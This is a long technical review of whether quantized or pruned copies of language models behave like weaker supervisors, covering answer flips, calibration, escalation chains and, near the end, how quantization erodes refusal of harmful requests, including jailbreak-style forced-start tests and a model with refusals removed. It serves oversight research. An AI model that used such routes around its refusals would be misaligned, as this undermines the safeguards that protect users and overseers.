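How much a student improves on its supervisor seems to depend on whether it can predict the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues tested this in a simpler experiment with SciQ, a dataset of science questions. They trained simple classifiers on the internal signals of a mid-sized model as it processed the questions. The supervisors used only some of the signals, while the student used all of them and so could reproduce any supervisor exactly. The student barely improved on its supervisor. When the researchers instead gave it randomly corrupted labels of the same accuracy, it did substantially better than its labels. They also added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 signals.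 The student then recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

In the most extreme version, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every prompt that gave the supervisor's verdict, so the student only had to copy it. The student recovered an average of 0.002 of the performance gap, compared with around 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence term, it recovered 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. In the main experiments, the strongest students copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues worry that this result is specific to their set-up, since a superhuman model might be very good at predicting people's mistakes.

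Simulating a weak supervisor by flipping labels at random is therefore likely to produce results that are too good. The student may seem able to overcome a weak teacher's limitations when it has only averaged out random errors. A degraded copy creates the same problem if its mistakes are effectively random to the student. A small model is a safer stand-in, but Burns and colleagues caution that its errors may also differ from those of people.

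### What the student inherits

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out this effect exactly for a simple class of students, such as those whose predictions are a weighted sum of fixed features. They measure error by its average square. In the simplest case, the student can represent some parts of the supervisor's error and not others. It inherits the parts it can represent, and training filters out the rest:

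student's error = A + inherited part of the supervisor's error

A is the error the student would have had with perfect labels. Suppose A is zero and two supervisors each have a squared error of 5. If the student can represent 4 of the first supervisor's 5 units of error but only 1 of the second's, its own error will be 4 after training on the first and 1 after training on the second. In an example from Li and Cai, the supervisors' average error is 5 in two different situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

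A less accurate supervisor may therefore be the better teacher if its errors are mostly of a kind the student can't learn. A developer can't tell which supervisor to use just by comparing their predictions. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same inputs and the same supervisor predictions, where only the unknown correct answers differ. Training on the first supervisor lowers the squared error by 3 in one situation and raises it by 1 in the other. A developer can use correct labels to choose a supervisor, and the number needed depends on how many supervisors are being compared rather than on the size of the student's representation.

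These results don't cover the fine-tuning of a whole language model, which isn't linear, but they suggest asking whether a model taught by its own degraded copy would inherit the copy's errors. It might, because the copy computes with altered versions of the model's features, which could make the errors easy for the model to represent. Rounding might instead produce errors with so little pattern that training filters them out. The theory is compatible with either outcome.

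### Flips behind a steady score

Researchers have to compare a copy's answers with the original's one by one to find out what kind of mistakes the copy makes. The flip rate is the share of items on which the two answers differ. In the following made-up example, the original and all three copies each answer 70 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly.

| Copy | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer | Accuracy | Flip rate |
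|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70% | 0% |
| B | 5 | 5 | 3 | 70% | 13% |
| C | 20 | 20 | 5 | 70% | 45% |

The change in accuracy is gains minus losses, divided by the number of questions. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) uses this accounting to compare quantized models. The flip rate adds gains and losses, so they can't cancel.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) tested six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks, mostly with chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families. Accuracy stayed within 2% of the original model's, and usually within 1%, but the flip rate was often 5% or more and reached 13.6%. Only 8-bit GPTQ left nearly all answers unchanged. The paper's flip rate leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, so copy B above would have a rate of 10%. Counting those changes would raise the paper's multiple-choice figures by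 roughly 20 to 40%.

Harder tasks had more flips. With the same 4-bit scheme, 8–16% of answers flipped on MMLU but only 3–6% on PIQA, an easier test of physical common sense. Two schemes flipped 12–30% of answers on grade-school mathematics problems, where the model has to write out several steps. When Dutta and colleagues pruned a 13-billion-parameter model by removing its last layers one by one, its MMLU accuracy barely changed, but flips rose almost linearly. Copies with many flips also did significantly worse in open-ended conversation, as judged by GPT-4. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, found that flips can also cancel out in overall bias scores.

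According to Dutta and colleagues, the gains and losses balance because wrong answers change more easily than right ones. In Llama-2-70B at 4 bits, 13.2% of the wrong answers on MMLU changed, against 5.0% of the right ones. On a four-choice question, a changed right answer is always a loss, while a changed wrong answer is a gain only if it moves to the correct one of the three other options. If the original model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and 5% of those answers change, that is 30 losses. If 15% of the 400 wrong answers change and half of those become correct, that is 30 gains. Half is more than the one third expected by chance, but the options aren't equally likely, and the correct one is often a close second.

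### Flips in models that judge

Most of these tests used ordinary question-answering models. *The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) tested reward models, which count as supervisors in an oversight ladder because developers train other models on their scores. One reward model with a billion parameters chose the better of two answers 88.41% of the time at full precision and 88.38% at 4 bits. The reduction to 4 bits changed 119 of its 2,985 decisions, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better.

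That was the most balanced case, though. Shewale and colleagues compared six reward models from one family under four 4-bit schemes, and losses outnumbered gains in all 24 combinations. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, one scheme produced 258 losses and 110 gains and lowered accuracy by almost 5 points. Losses probably outnumber gains because a good judge makes few wrong decisions that could be corrected, even if each of them is more likely to change than a right one.

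They also let reward models choose the best of 64 candidate solutions to mathematics problems. Across six pairings of model and quantization scheme, the quantized judge picked a different solution for 14.6–65.7% of the problems, but the final answer changed for only 2.6–9.6% because many of the solutions led to the same answer. On a harder test with persuasive wrong solutions, one scheme made the smaller judges easier to fool (146 losses and 54 gains), while another made a second family of models harder to fool. A developer could not have predicted either effect from the benchmark score alone.

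### Why close calls change first

The margin is the gap between a model's scores for its top two options. If the original model scores them at 3.0 and 2.6, the margin is 0.4. Rounding the weights moves both scores a little. The order can't change if each score moves by less than 0.2, and *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) includes a general proof of this condition. But if the first score fell by 0.2 and the second rose by 0.3, the options would swap places. The same changes wouldn't affect the order if the margin were 4.

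Shewale and colleagues turned this into a formula by treating the disturbance as random, with a bell-curve distribution centred on zero:

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

Here m is the original's margin, σ is the typical size of the disturbance to that margin, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. The chance of a flip is 46% when the margin is a tenth of σ, 16% when the two are equal, 2.3% when the margin is twice σ and about 0.1% when it is three times σ. In their reward models, between 89% and 100% of flips had margins below twice σ. Small margins also help explain why small judges are fragile. In one series of models, 25% of decisions had margins below twice σ at 0.6 billion parameters, compared with 7% at 8 billion.

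The formula predicted too many flips in all 30 settings with ordinary reward models, and sometimes far too few for general language models that judge by stating a verdict. One of those models changed 37.6% of its decisions, including some with margins several times σ, when the formula predicted 23.6%.

Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) proposed a further effect in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*. According to the summary in *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), they found that quantization shrinks margins roughly in proportion:

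m′ ≈ c × m + b

The new margin is m′, and c is usually below one. They report that this line predicts the flip rates of 16 language models. Shrinking alone can't flip an answer, because a positive margin multiplied by a positive number stays positive. But it makes the rest of the disturbance more likely to flip the answer. With a σ of 0.5, an answer with a margin of 1.0 has a 2.3% chance of flipping. If quantization first shrinks the margin to 0.7, the chance rises to 8%.

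Other evidence on shrinkage is mixed. *HiFA4* (2026) tests 4-bit arithmetic in the attention layers of language models. The simplest 4-bit version had noticeably smaller margins, even on questions that every version answered correctly. But in *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), quantizing a 7-billion-parameter model hardly increased the number of near ties. *Sirius-Tiamat* tests the proposal on a small model that picks from a list of options, and c stayed between 0.95 and 1.01. Margins fell by a roughly constant amount (0.43 at 4 bits and 1.23 at 3 bits), and the scatter around that shift grew. Whether margins shrink or shift may depend on the model and the method.

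There is much stronger evidence that close calls change first. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), the original model gave its top option a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of the questions, and those questions accounted for 86–100% of the flips, depending on the format. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, the rate of change varied with the kind of question. At 4 bits, the model changed 4.3% of its decisions on the kinds of task it was trained for, where the typical margin was 5.7, and 21.4% on public benchmark questions, where the typical margin was 0.7. This is a problem for overseers because a degraded copy will differ from its original most often on difficult cases, where people most need help.

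### Noise or gaps in knowledge

A smaller model often fails because it never learned something, and it may rank the right answer so low that asking again won't help. If a degraded copy's mistakes were like random noise, the copy would usually still rank the right answer near the top, and it would rarely miss questions that the original model answered with high confidence.

At 4 bits and above, most of the evidence suggests that quantization acts like random noise. Dutta and colleagues found that the probabilities quantized copies gave to each token of a text looked like the original's with symmetric noise added. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) reports that in two models that fill in several words at once, quantization flips 47% and 51% of near ties, about what chance would give. Confident answers hardly change. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*,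 the most disruptive 4-bit version of one model changed the answers to only 11 of the 18,125 questions on which the original was at least 90% confident. A much smaller model would presumably miss more of those questions. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* finds that quantized models can mostly still solve the same programming tasks within 50 attempts, which is also consistent with noise.

Among Burns and colleagues' six label sets, the one with errors where the strong model is unsure is probably the closest match to these flips. The match is loose because Burns and colleagues gave a wrong label to every item they selected, while quantization changes only some of the close calls and corrects a few of the original model's mistakes.

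However, even mild rounding disturbs the same question in the same way every time, because the damaged weights stay the same. Asking again therefore doesn't average the error away, as it would with random noise. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The texts on which one method did the most damage were largely the same for the other, with an average correlation of 0.82. The size of the original model's internal signals helped predict which texts these were. Students start copying their supervisor's mistakes when they can predict where it fails, and a student made from the original model might learn to do so because it has access to those signals.

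Quantized image classifiers show a similar overlap. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026), two conversion tools flipped the classifier's answers on the same images about 32 times as often as chance would predict. Some overlap is inevitable if both tools mainly flip close calls, so this is weaker evidence of a pattern than it looks. Quantized models also often make the same kinds of mistakes as the original. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), which studies models that call software tools, only 0.18% of the failures after quantization were of a kind the original never produced. The proposed explanation is that a flip replaces the original's top answer with its second-ranked one, which was already its most likely mistake.

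If a copy's mistakes are mainly the original's own plus some random errors, using it to train the original is like using the mixture in the SciQ experiment. The original would remove the random errors and end up about where it started.

The larger difficulty is that most of this evidence comes from copies that are nearly as accurate as their originals. A copy that stands in for a clearly weaker model usually needs 3 bits or fewer, and the noise account starts to fail at that precision. *Sirius-Tiamat* measures how well the original's margins predict which answers will flip, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The value was 0.98 at 6 bits and 0.91 at 4 bits, but 0.78 at 3 bits, so more of the flips fell on answers with fairly large margins. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, describes two kinds of failure. In the milder kind, the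 network's computations keep their pattern while errors build up and blur the information. At 2 bits, the paper reports, the computation itself tends to collapse.

Some degraded copies do lose knowledge, including the 4-bit models in *Bits and Memories*. The pruned models that Jin and colleagues tested lost abilities in the same order as smaller models. Heavily pruned copies may therefore imitate a small model better than rounded copies do, but it isn't known whether they forget the same facts that a small model fails to learn.

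A direct test would add to Burns and colleagues' comparison a set of labels from a degraded copy that is exactly as accurate as the weak model. If the student kept improving throughout training, as it often did with random errors, the copy would be unrealistically easy to learn from. If the student improved at first and then began to repeat the copy's mistakes, the copy would at least resemble a small model as a supervisor. No one appears to have published such a test.

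## Confidence and calibration

Quantization tends to flip a model's close decisions. This would do little harm if the degraded copy marked those decisions as doubtful, because it could then pass them to a stronger model or a person. So a good stand-in for a smaller model needs to have similar confidence as well as make similar mistakes.

### Deciding which cases to pass on

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, built a chain of three judges: Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each judge chose the better of two texts and gave a confidence score. The chain kept the verdict if the score reached a threshold and otherwise sent the pair to the next judge. If GPT-4's confidence was also too low, the chain gave no verdict. On a set of chatbot conversations, the chain judged 79.1% of the pairs and agreed with people more than 80% of the time, a level that GPT-4 almost never reached when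 it had to judge every pair. The two weaker judges supplied 88.1% of the verdicts.

The chain depends on well-chosen thresholds. In a test on summaries, Jung and colleagues aimed for 90% agreement with people. When they accepted any verdict the judges gave with at least 90% confidence, none of 1,000 runs reached the target. When they instead set the thresholds using 500 examples with human labels, 90.8% of runs reached it, though the chain then judged only 55.7% of the pairs.

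Escalation can't catch mistakes that the first judge makes confidently, and a second judge may make the same mistakes anyway. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an experiment by Rao and Callison-Burch in which three cheap judges repeated nearly all of another judge's most confident errors. Escalation saves money more easily than it improves accuracy. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), chains of judges matched the best single language model at less than half its cost on seven test sets, but one of the strongest chains still scored 1.4 points below the best judge available.

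### Level and ranking

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a judge answers 100 questions:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 0.15 |
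| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. A perfectly calibrated judge would have an ECE of 0.

A low ECE doesn't mean that the confidence is useful. The judge above gets 67 questions right, so if it always gave a confidence of 67%, its ECE would be 0, but nobody could use that number to decide which answers to check. To be useful for escalation, confidence should tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The usual measure of this is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for the constant judge, 1 for a perfect ranking, and about 0.61 for the judge in the table.

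Weaker judges did worse on both measures when Jung and colleagues took the probability of the chosen verdict as its confidence:

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72.4% | 0.217 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.4% | 0.293 | 0.58 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8% | 0.374 | 0.46 |

These models come from different developers, so size isn't the only difference between them. Still, a realistic stand-in for a weak judge should probably be overconfident and poor at ranking its own answers. Both measures also depend heavily on how researchers obtain the confidence. When Jung and colleagues showed each judge several people's past preferences, one person at a time, and averaged the resulting probabilities, Mistral-7B's ECE fell to 0.075 and its AUROC rose to 0.63. A comparison between a degraded copy and a smaller model therefore has to use the same method for both.

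### What 4-bit rounding does

Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024), in *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, provided the best-known early result. They used GPTQ to round models from four families to 4 bits: BLOOM and OPT in several sizes up to 13 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-7B. They then tested the models on six sets of questions, mostly about common sense. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the likely continuation of a scene, all four models of about 7 billion parameters gave the true answer a lower average probability after rounding:

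| Model | True answer, before | True answer, after | Chosen answer, before | Chosen answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 46.2% | 45.2% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| OPT | 50.4% | 49.8% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Mistral | 61.1% | 59.7% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| LLaMA | 56.8% | 53.7% | 96.8% | 96.5% |

The last two columns suggest that the degraded copies didn't become much less confident. Confidence in wrong answers stayed at about 95%. These models put about 96% of their probability on whichever answer they choose, so the average probability on the true answer nearly equals their accuracy. For the four originals, the two figures differ by at most 0.3 points. Most of the drop in this average probably reflects lost accuracy.

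Rounding generally raised calibration error. The largest effect was on LLaMA-7B, whose error on HellaSwag rose from 37.8 to about 41.9 on a scale of 100. But on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the error fell by 2.9 points for the smallest BLOOM model and by 3.5 for the smallest OPT model. Proskurina and colleagues also grouped the HellaSwag questions by the original model's confidence, and found that rounding changed the probabilities most where the original had been unsure. This fits the evidence that a model's answers change first where its top choices were nearly tied.

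Rounding can improve calibration. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) tested models that match images with text. After rounding, calibration often improved in models trained on carefully selected data and worsened in those trained on noisy web data.

The texts used to tune the quantizer also matter. GPTQ runs a small set of sample texts through the model and adjusts the rounding to preserve its behaviour on them. (Engineers call these texts "calibration data", a term unrelated to calibrated confidence.) *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* compared many such sets on eight models and nine benchmarks, all at 4 bits. On a benchmark that asks whether a passage contains the answer to a question, copies tuned on Wikipedia text made the same decision as the original 74.5% of the time. Agreement rose to 85.0% when three quarters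 of the tuning texts were questions on which the original was nearly undecided. On six ordinary multiple-choice tests, however, copies tuned on that mixture agreed with the original slightly less often than copies tuned on random task questions (81.8% against 83.6%).

In the same experiments, rounding narrowed the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers. On the six multiple-choice tests, the originals averaged 84.2% confidence when right and 70.7% when wrong, a gap of 13.5 points. Copies tuned on random task questions averaged 81.2% and 68.8%, a gap of 12.3 points. This modest loss suggests that 4-bit copies keep most of the original's ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

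### Does a copy know the same subjects best?

An overseer might deserve trust on history questions but not on science questions. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, tested whether rounding a model's weights changes how subjects rank by the informativeness of its confidence. Llama-3-8B answered the same 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits per weight and in a GGUF format with about 5 bits per weight.

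| Subject | AUROC, 16 bits | AUROC, 5 bits | M-ratio, 16 bits | M-ratio, 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.680 | 0.710 | 1.54 | 0.61 |
| History | 0.672 | 0.669 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Geography | 0.668 | 0.629 | 0.80 | 1.21 |
| Science | 0.643 | 0.619 | 1.44 | 1.35 |

Ranking the subjects by AUROC gives the same order in both versions. The M-ratio, a measure from psychology meant to correct for difficulty, divides a score for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones by a score for performance on the questions. Ranking by M-ratio gives two uncorrelated orders, and arts moves from best to worst.

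Cacioli attributes the reshuffling to dividing by the performance score, which rounding changed by different amounts in different subjects. This probably explains most of it, although in arts the confidence score also fell a lot, from 0.86 at 16 bits to 0.54 at 5 bits. Some performance scores were so low that the ratio becomes unstable, so AUROC is the safer measure here. But the result covers only one model, mild rounding and four subjects, three of which are almost tied at 16 bits. Two unrelated orderings of four subjects would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching exactly.

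The choice of measure had practical consequences. Cacioli had used M-ratios from a 5-bit copy to pick science as the subject most in need of training, then trained and tested the model at 16 bits. The training didn't produce the expected improvement, and science had one of the highest M-ratios at 16 bits.

### A smaller model beside a quantized larger one

*Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of size with precision. Ferdous gave three versions of Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, the same 100 photographs of food and asked them to pick the dish from four options. Ferdous tested each photograph clean and with six kinds of damage, such as blur, glare and low light, each at three strengths, for a total of 19 conditions. Ferdous recorded both the confidence the model stated in words and its internal confidence, the average probability of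 the tokens in its answer.

| Version | Accuracy | AUROC, internal | AUROC, stated | Replies that stated a confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, 16 bits | 90.4% | 0.95 | 0.56 | 99% |
| 2 billion parameters, 4 bits | 88.8% | 0.80 | 0.61 | 64% |
| 7 billion parameters, 4 bits | 93.5% | 0.98 | 0.69 | 100% |

Quantizing the small model lowered its accuracy by only 1.6 points but badly damaged its internal ranking, a much larger loss than the multiple-choice results above would suggest. The quantized larger model still had a better internal ranking than the full-precision small model. If a researcher used it as a stand-in for the small model, it would pass on its mistakes more reliably than the small model would.

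The difference becomes serious when conditions change. Ferdous set a confidence threshold for each 4-bit model so that it would answer 90% of the questions on clean photographs, then kept that threshold for the damaged ones. Under the strongest glare, the larger model answered only 44% of the questions, all correctly. The smaller model answered 65%, and its wrong answers amounted to 12% of all the questions.

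The small model at 16 bits is also a real example of confidence that is well calibrated but poor at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.011, better than the 0.053 of its internal confidence, but was close to useless for finding errors.

This experiment didn't include the 7-billion-parameter model at full precision, so it can't show how much ranking ability the larger model lost to quantization. With 100 photographs and about 90% accuracy, each condition also has only around ten errors. The quantized larger model was still more accurate than the small one. Testing it as a stand-in would require rounding its weights more coarsely until the two models' accuracies matched, which could make its ranking much worse.

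### Pruning and dropout

There is less evidence on pruned models. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Attention layers combine information from different positions in a text. Calibration worsened in 31 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. Most of the exceptions involved Qwen3 models, whose calibration often improved on sentiment tests.

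Accuracy was a poor guide to these changes. The results for Llama-2-7B on BoolQ include movements in both directions:

| Attention layers removed | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 0.029 |
| 8 | 76.5% | 0.071 |
| 12 | 74.7% | 0.073 |
| 15 | 68.8% | 0.018 |

Tropeano and colleagues found that removing eight layers from a model barely changed its accuracy but more than doubled its calibration error. Removing 15 made the model much less accurate but better calibrated than the original. They didn't measure AUROC, so it is unclear whether these models could still rank their answers by how likely they were to be correct. They also know of no comparison with methods that delete individual weights, such as SparseGPT and Wanda, which are the more natural way to make a degraded copy.

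Most research on dropout uses it to measure the uncertainty of an intact model. Engineers leave dropout on and run the model several times, and if the answer's probabilities vary between runs, they treat the answer as doubtful. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) had each model solve mathematics problems normally, then reran only the final answer with dropout on. For Llama-3.1-8B on a hard test, the ECE was 0.152 with this method and 0.622 with the plain probability of the answer. The method took about five runs per answer, and they had to tune the dropout rate for each model and dataset. In *UAT-LITE* (2026), dropout also improved the calibration of BERT, an older language model, but less than a simple correction applied afterwards did. These results don't show how well calibrated a model would be if dropout had made it weaker.

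### What recalibration can repair

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's scores by the same number before turning them into probabilities. If two options have scores of 3 and 1, the model gives the first a probability of 88%. Dividing both scores by 2 lowers this to 73%. The first option is still the more probable one, so the correction changes the model's confidence but doesn't undo any flips.

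Recalibration can correct a degraded model's confidence very well. In *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection*, copies tuned on Wikipedia text had an average expected calibration error (ECE) 0.015 above the originals' on six multiple-choice tests. After temperature scaling, the copies' ECE was 0.048 below that of the uncorrected originals. Ma and colleagues used a curve that converts each confidence into an expected accuracy, and found that 50 examples with known answers were enough to improve calibration substantially.

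Such a curve can't repair a bad ranking, because it never moves a lower confidence above a higher one. If a copy gives a wrong answer 80% and a right one 70%, recalibration might lower these to 60% and 55%, but the wrong answer still has the higher confidence. Improving the ranking takes new information, such as a second run with the options in a different order. *One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) tested another source, disagreement between two precisions of the same model. More flexible corrections can change the answers. In *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection*, one such correction raised average accuracy from 68.3% to 70.3% but reduced agreement with the originals from 82.5% to 77.7%.

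Corrections also don't transfer reliably. When Ma and colleagues applied a curve fitted on Qwen3-4B to Llama-3.1-8B, the ECE on grade-school mathematics rose from 0.166 to about 0.62. A model and its degraded copy are far more alike than those two models, but it would be safer to fit the correction on the copy. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set its thresholds for answering this way. The error rate stayed below the 10% limit at 16, 8 and 4 bits in all three models tested, but the quantized models could answer fewer questions, most noticeably Gemma.

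Better calibration is an advantage in a trusted checker or a training supervisor, but a well-calibrated degraded copy would be a poor research proxy for an overconfident small model. Researchers could set the copy's temperature to match the small model's overconfidence. They would still have to compare the two models' AUROC, because changing the temperature doesn't affect it on two-option questions.

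## Refusal and bias after quantization

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests and to treat groups of people evenly. If quantization weakened the effects of this training in step with general ability, developers could predict a degraded copy's safety behaviour from its loss of ability. The copy would also be a more believable stand-in for a small model, since small models often refuse less reliably than large ones from the same family.

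Results from the Qwen3 family give a first reason to doubt that a degraded model behaves like a smaller one. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) tested models of several sizes on 313 dangerous requests. The 1.7-billion-parameter model refused 38% of them and gave harmful answers to 20%, while the 8-billion-parameter model refused 75% and gave harmful answers to 7%. If a degraded copy behaved like a smaller model, rounding the larger model to 4 bits would move its figures towards the smaller one's. Instead, they moved further away, with refusals rising to 79% and harmful answers falling to 5%. These changes are small enough to be due to chance, and 4-bit rounding only slightly reduces the ability of a model this size.

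### Steady quality, falling refusal

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether a quality score can replace a safety test. The study covers 51 combinations of model and number format, drawn from six models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters in various GGUF formats and in 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ versions. Three scores measured the quality of ordinary answers, mostly by their resemblance to reference texts. The safety tests covered refusal of harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks, truthfulness and social bias.

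For each of six models, Kadadekar calculated how quality and safety correlated across formats. In all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. Chance alone would produce mixed signs in most pairings, because if each model's correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, all six would agree only about 3% of the time. The result is evidence against a strong link common to all models, but it doesn't show that quality and safety move in opposite directions.

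Ten individual copies make the case better. In each, quality held roughly steady or rose while refusal of harmful requests fell by at least 11 percentage points:

| Copy | Change in quality score | Change in refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
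| Mistral-7B, AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 3-bit GGUF | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2-bit GGUF | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B, 2-bit GGUF | −2.1 | −11.4 |

A developer who checked only quality would probably have approved all ten. But the quality score is BERTScore, which measures how similar a text is in meaning to a reference text. Rounding is unlikely to have made a one-billion-parameter model 8 points more capable, so the score probably reflects style or length as well as ability. The table therefore shows that refusal can collapse while this kind of score stays high, but not that ability was unaffected.

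The format mattered more than the number of bits. The table includes seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies, all of which have 4 bits per weight, but no 4-bit GGUF copies. Kadadekar also had an AI judge label the refusals. By its labels, the largest change among the GGUF copies was 2.7 points at 4 bits, 8.2 at 3 bits and 16.4 at 2 bits. The largest change was 51.4 points for GPTQ and 56.8 for AWQ. The GGUF copies ran in different software from the others, which could explain part of the gap.

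The results also depend heavily on how refusals are counted. The table shows a 3-bit GGUF copy losing 13.6 points, but by the judge's labels no such copy changed by more than 8.2. For one 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B, the refusal rates from the judge and from a simple text search for refusal phrases differed by 65 points. Kadadekar had a second AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 replies. It agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them, and all ten cases remained. However, no human checked the labels, and two AI judges can make the same mistakes. The study also leaves open what happens in models much larger than 7 billion parameters.

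### Audits that disagree

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, compared four quantization methods on two models. They asked each version 1,067 difficult safety questions and used an AI judge to mark each reply as safe or unsafe. The judge agreed with human raters 92% of the time. The table gives the percentage of safe replies.

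| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| QuIP#, 4 bits | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| QuIP#, 2 bits | 84.3 | 70.1 |

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) describes an audit of 66 quantized variants in which no method was consistently safest. QUIK, which leaves the most influential weights unrounded, was the safest 4-bit method for Llama but the least safe for Mistral. Using fewer bits did not always reduce safety, since the 2-bit AQLM copy of Llama gave more safe replies than the 4-bit QuIP# copy.

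The same audit allows a cleaner test of whether safety declines with ability, because Kharinaev and colleagues also gave the models multiple-choice questions about what is safe. These measure knowledge rather than willingness to refuse. The original Llama scored 73.9%, its 4-bit QuIP# copy 63.3% and its 2-bit QuIP# copy 54.7%. Going from 4 bits to 2 lowered the score by almost 9 points, while the share of safe replies stayed at about 84%.

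In the same study, a version of Llama whose tendency to refuse had been deliberately removed scored 73.9% on the multiple-choice questions, the same as the original, but only 63.3% of its replies were safe. A model can evidently recognize what is harmful and still help with it. This matters for overseers, which usually have to recognize harmful output from another model. A copy may still judge harm well after losing some of its refusals, or judge it poorly even though it refuses reliably.

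Human raters judged replies from the original Llama model and two of its copies. They marked 7.4% of the original's replies as unsafe, compared with 7.8% of the QUIK copy's and 13.5% of the 2-bit QuIP# copy's. Garbled or repetitive replies rose from 0.7% to 6.3% in the 2-bit copy, so general ability and safety did decline together in that case.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion, finding that all four methods they tested weakened safety in both of their models. Three of those methods include further training, which can erode refusals even when the training texts are harmless, so only AWQ isolates the effect of rounding. Chen and colleagues tested AWQ with settings that make a model's replies more random and its refusals less reliable. Under those settings, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 29.8% to 42.4% for Llama-2-7B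 and from 9.4% to 17.9% for Gemma-7B. Llama's conversation quality score fell only from 6.65 to 6.51 out of 10.

At ordinary settings, Llama-2-7B complied with only 0.3% of the harmful requests. A model that refuses nearly everything can hardly become safer, so an audit of such models will tend to find only losses in safety. This can't explain the AWQ results, but it is a reason to be careful about claiming that quantization always weakens refusal.

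### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya looked for a more basic reason why audits disagree. The study compares each of three chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, with its quantized copies on the same prompts. It has two main tests. In the forced-start test, the model is given a harmful request and the opening of a cooperative reply, which it then continues. In the free-start test, the model receives requests worded to get around its refusals and begins the reply itself. An AI judge then decides whether the reply fulfills the request.

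Kaya began with 8-bit copies, which predict text almost exactly as well as the originals. Running an original twice gave identical replies every time, so any difference had to come from the rounding. In the forced-start test, the 8-bit copies differed from their originals as follows:

| Model | Identical replies | Judgements that changed | Change in compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8% | 9.6% | +0.7 points |
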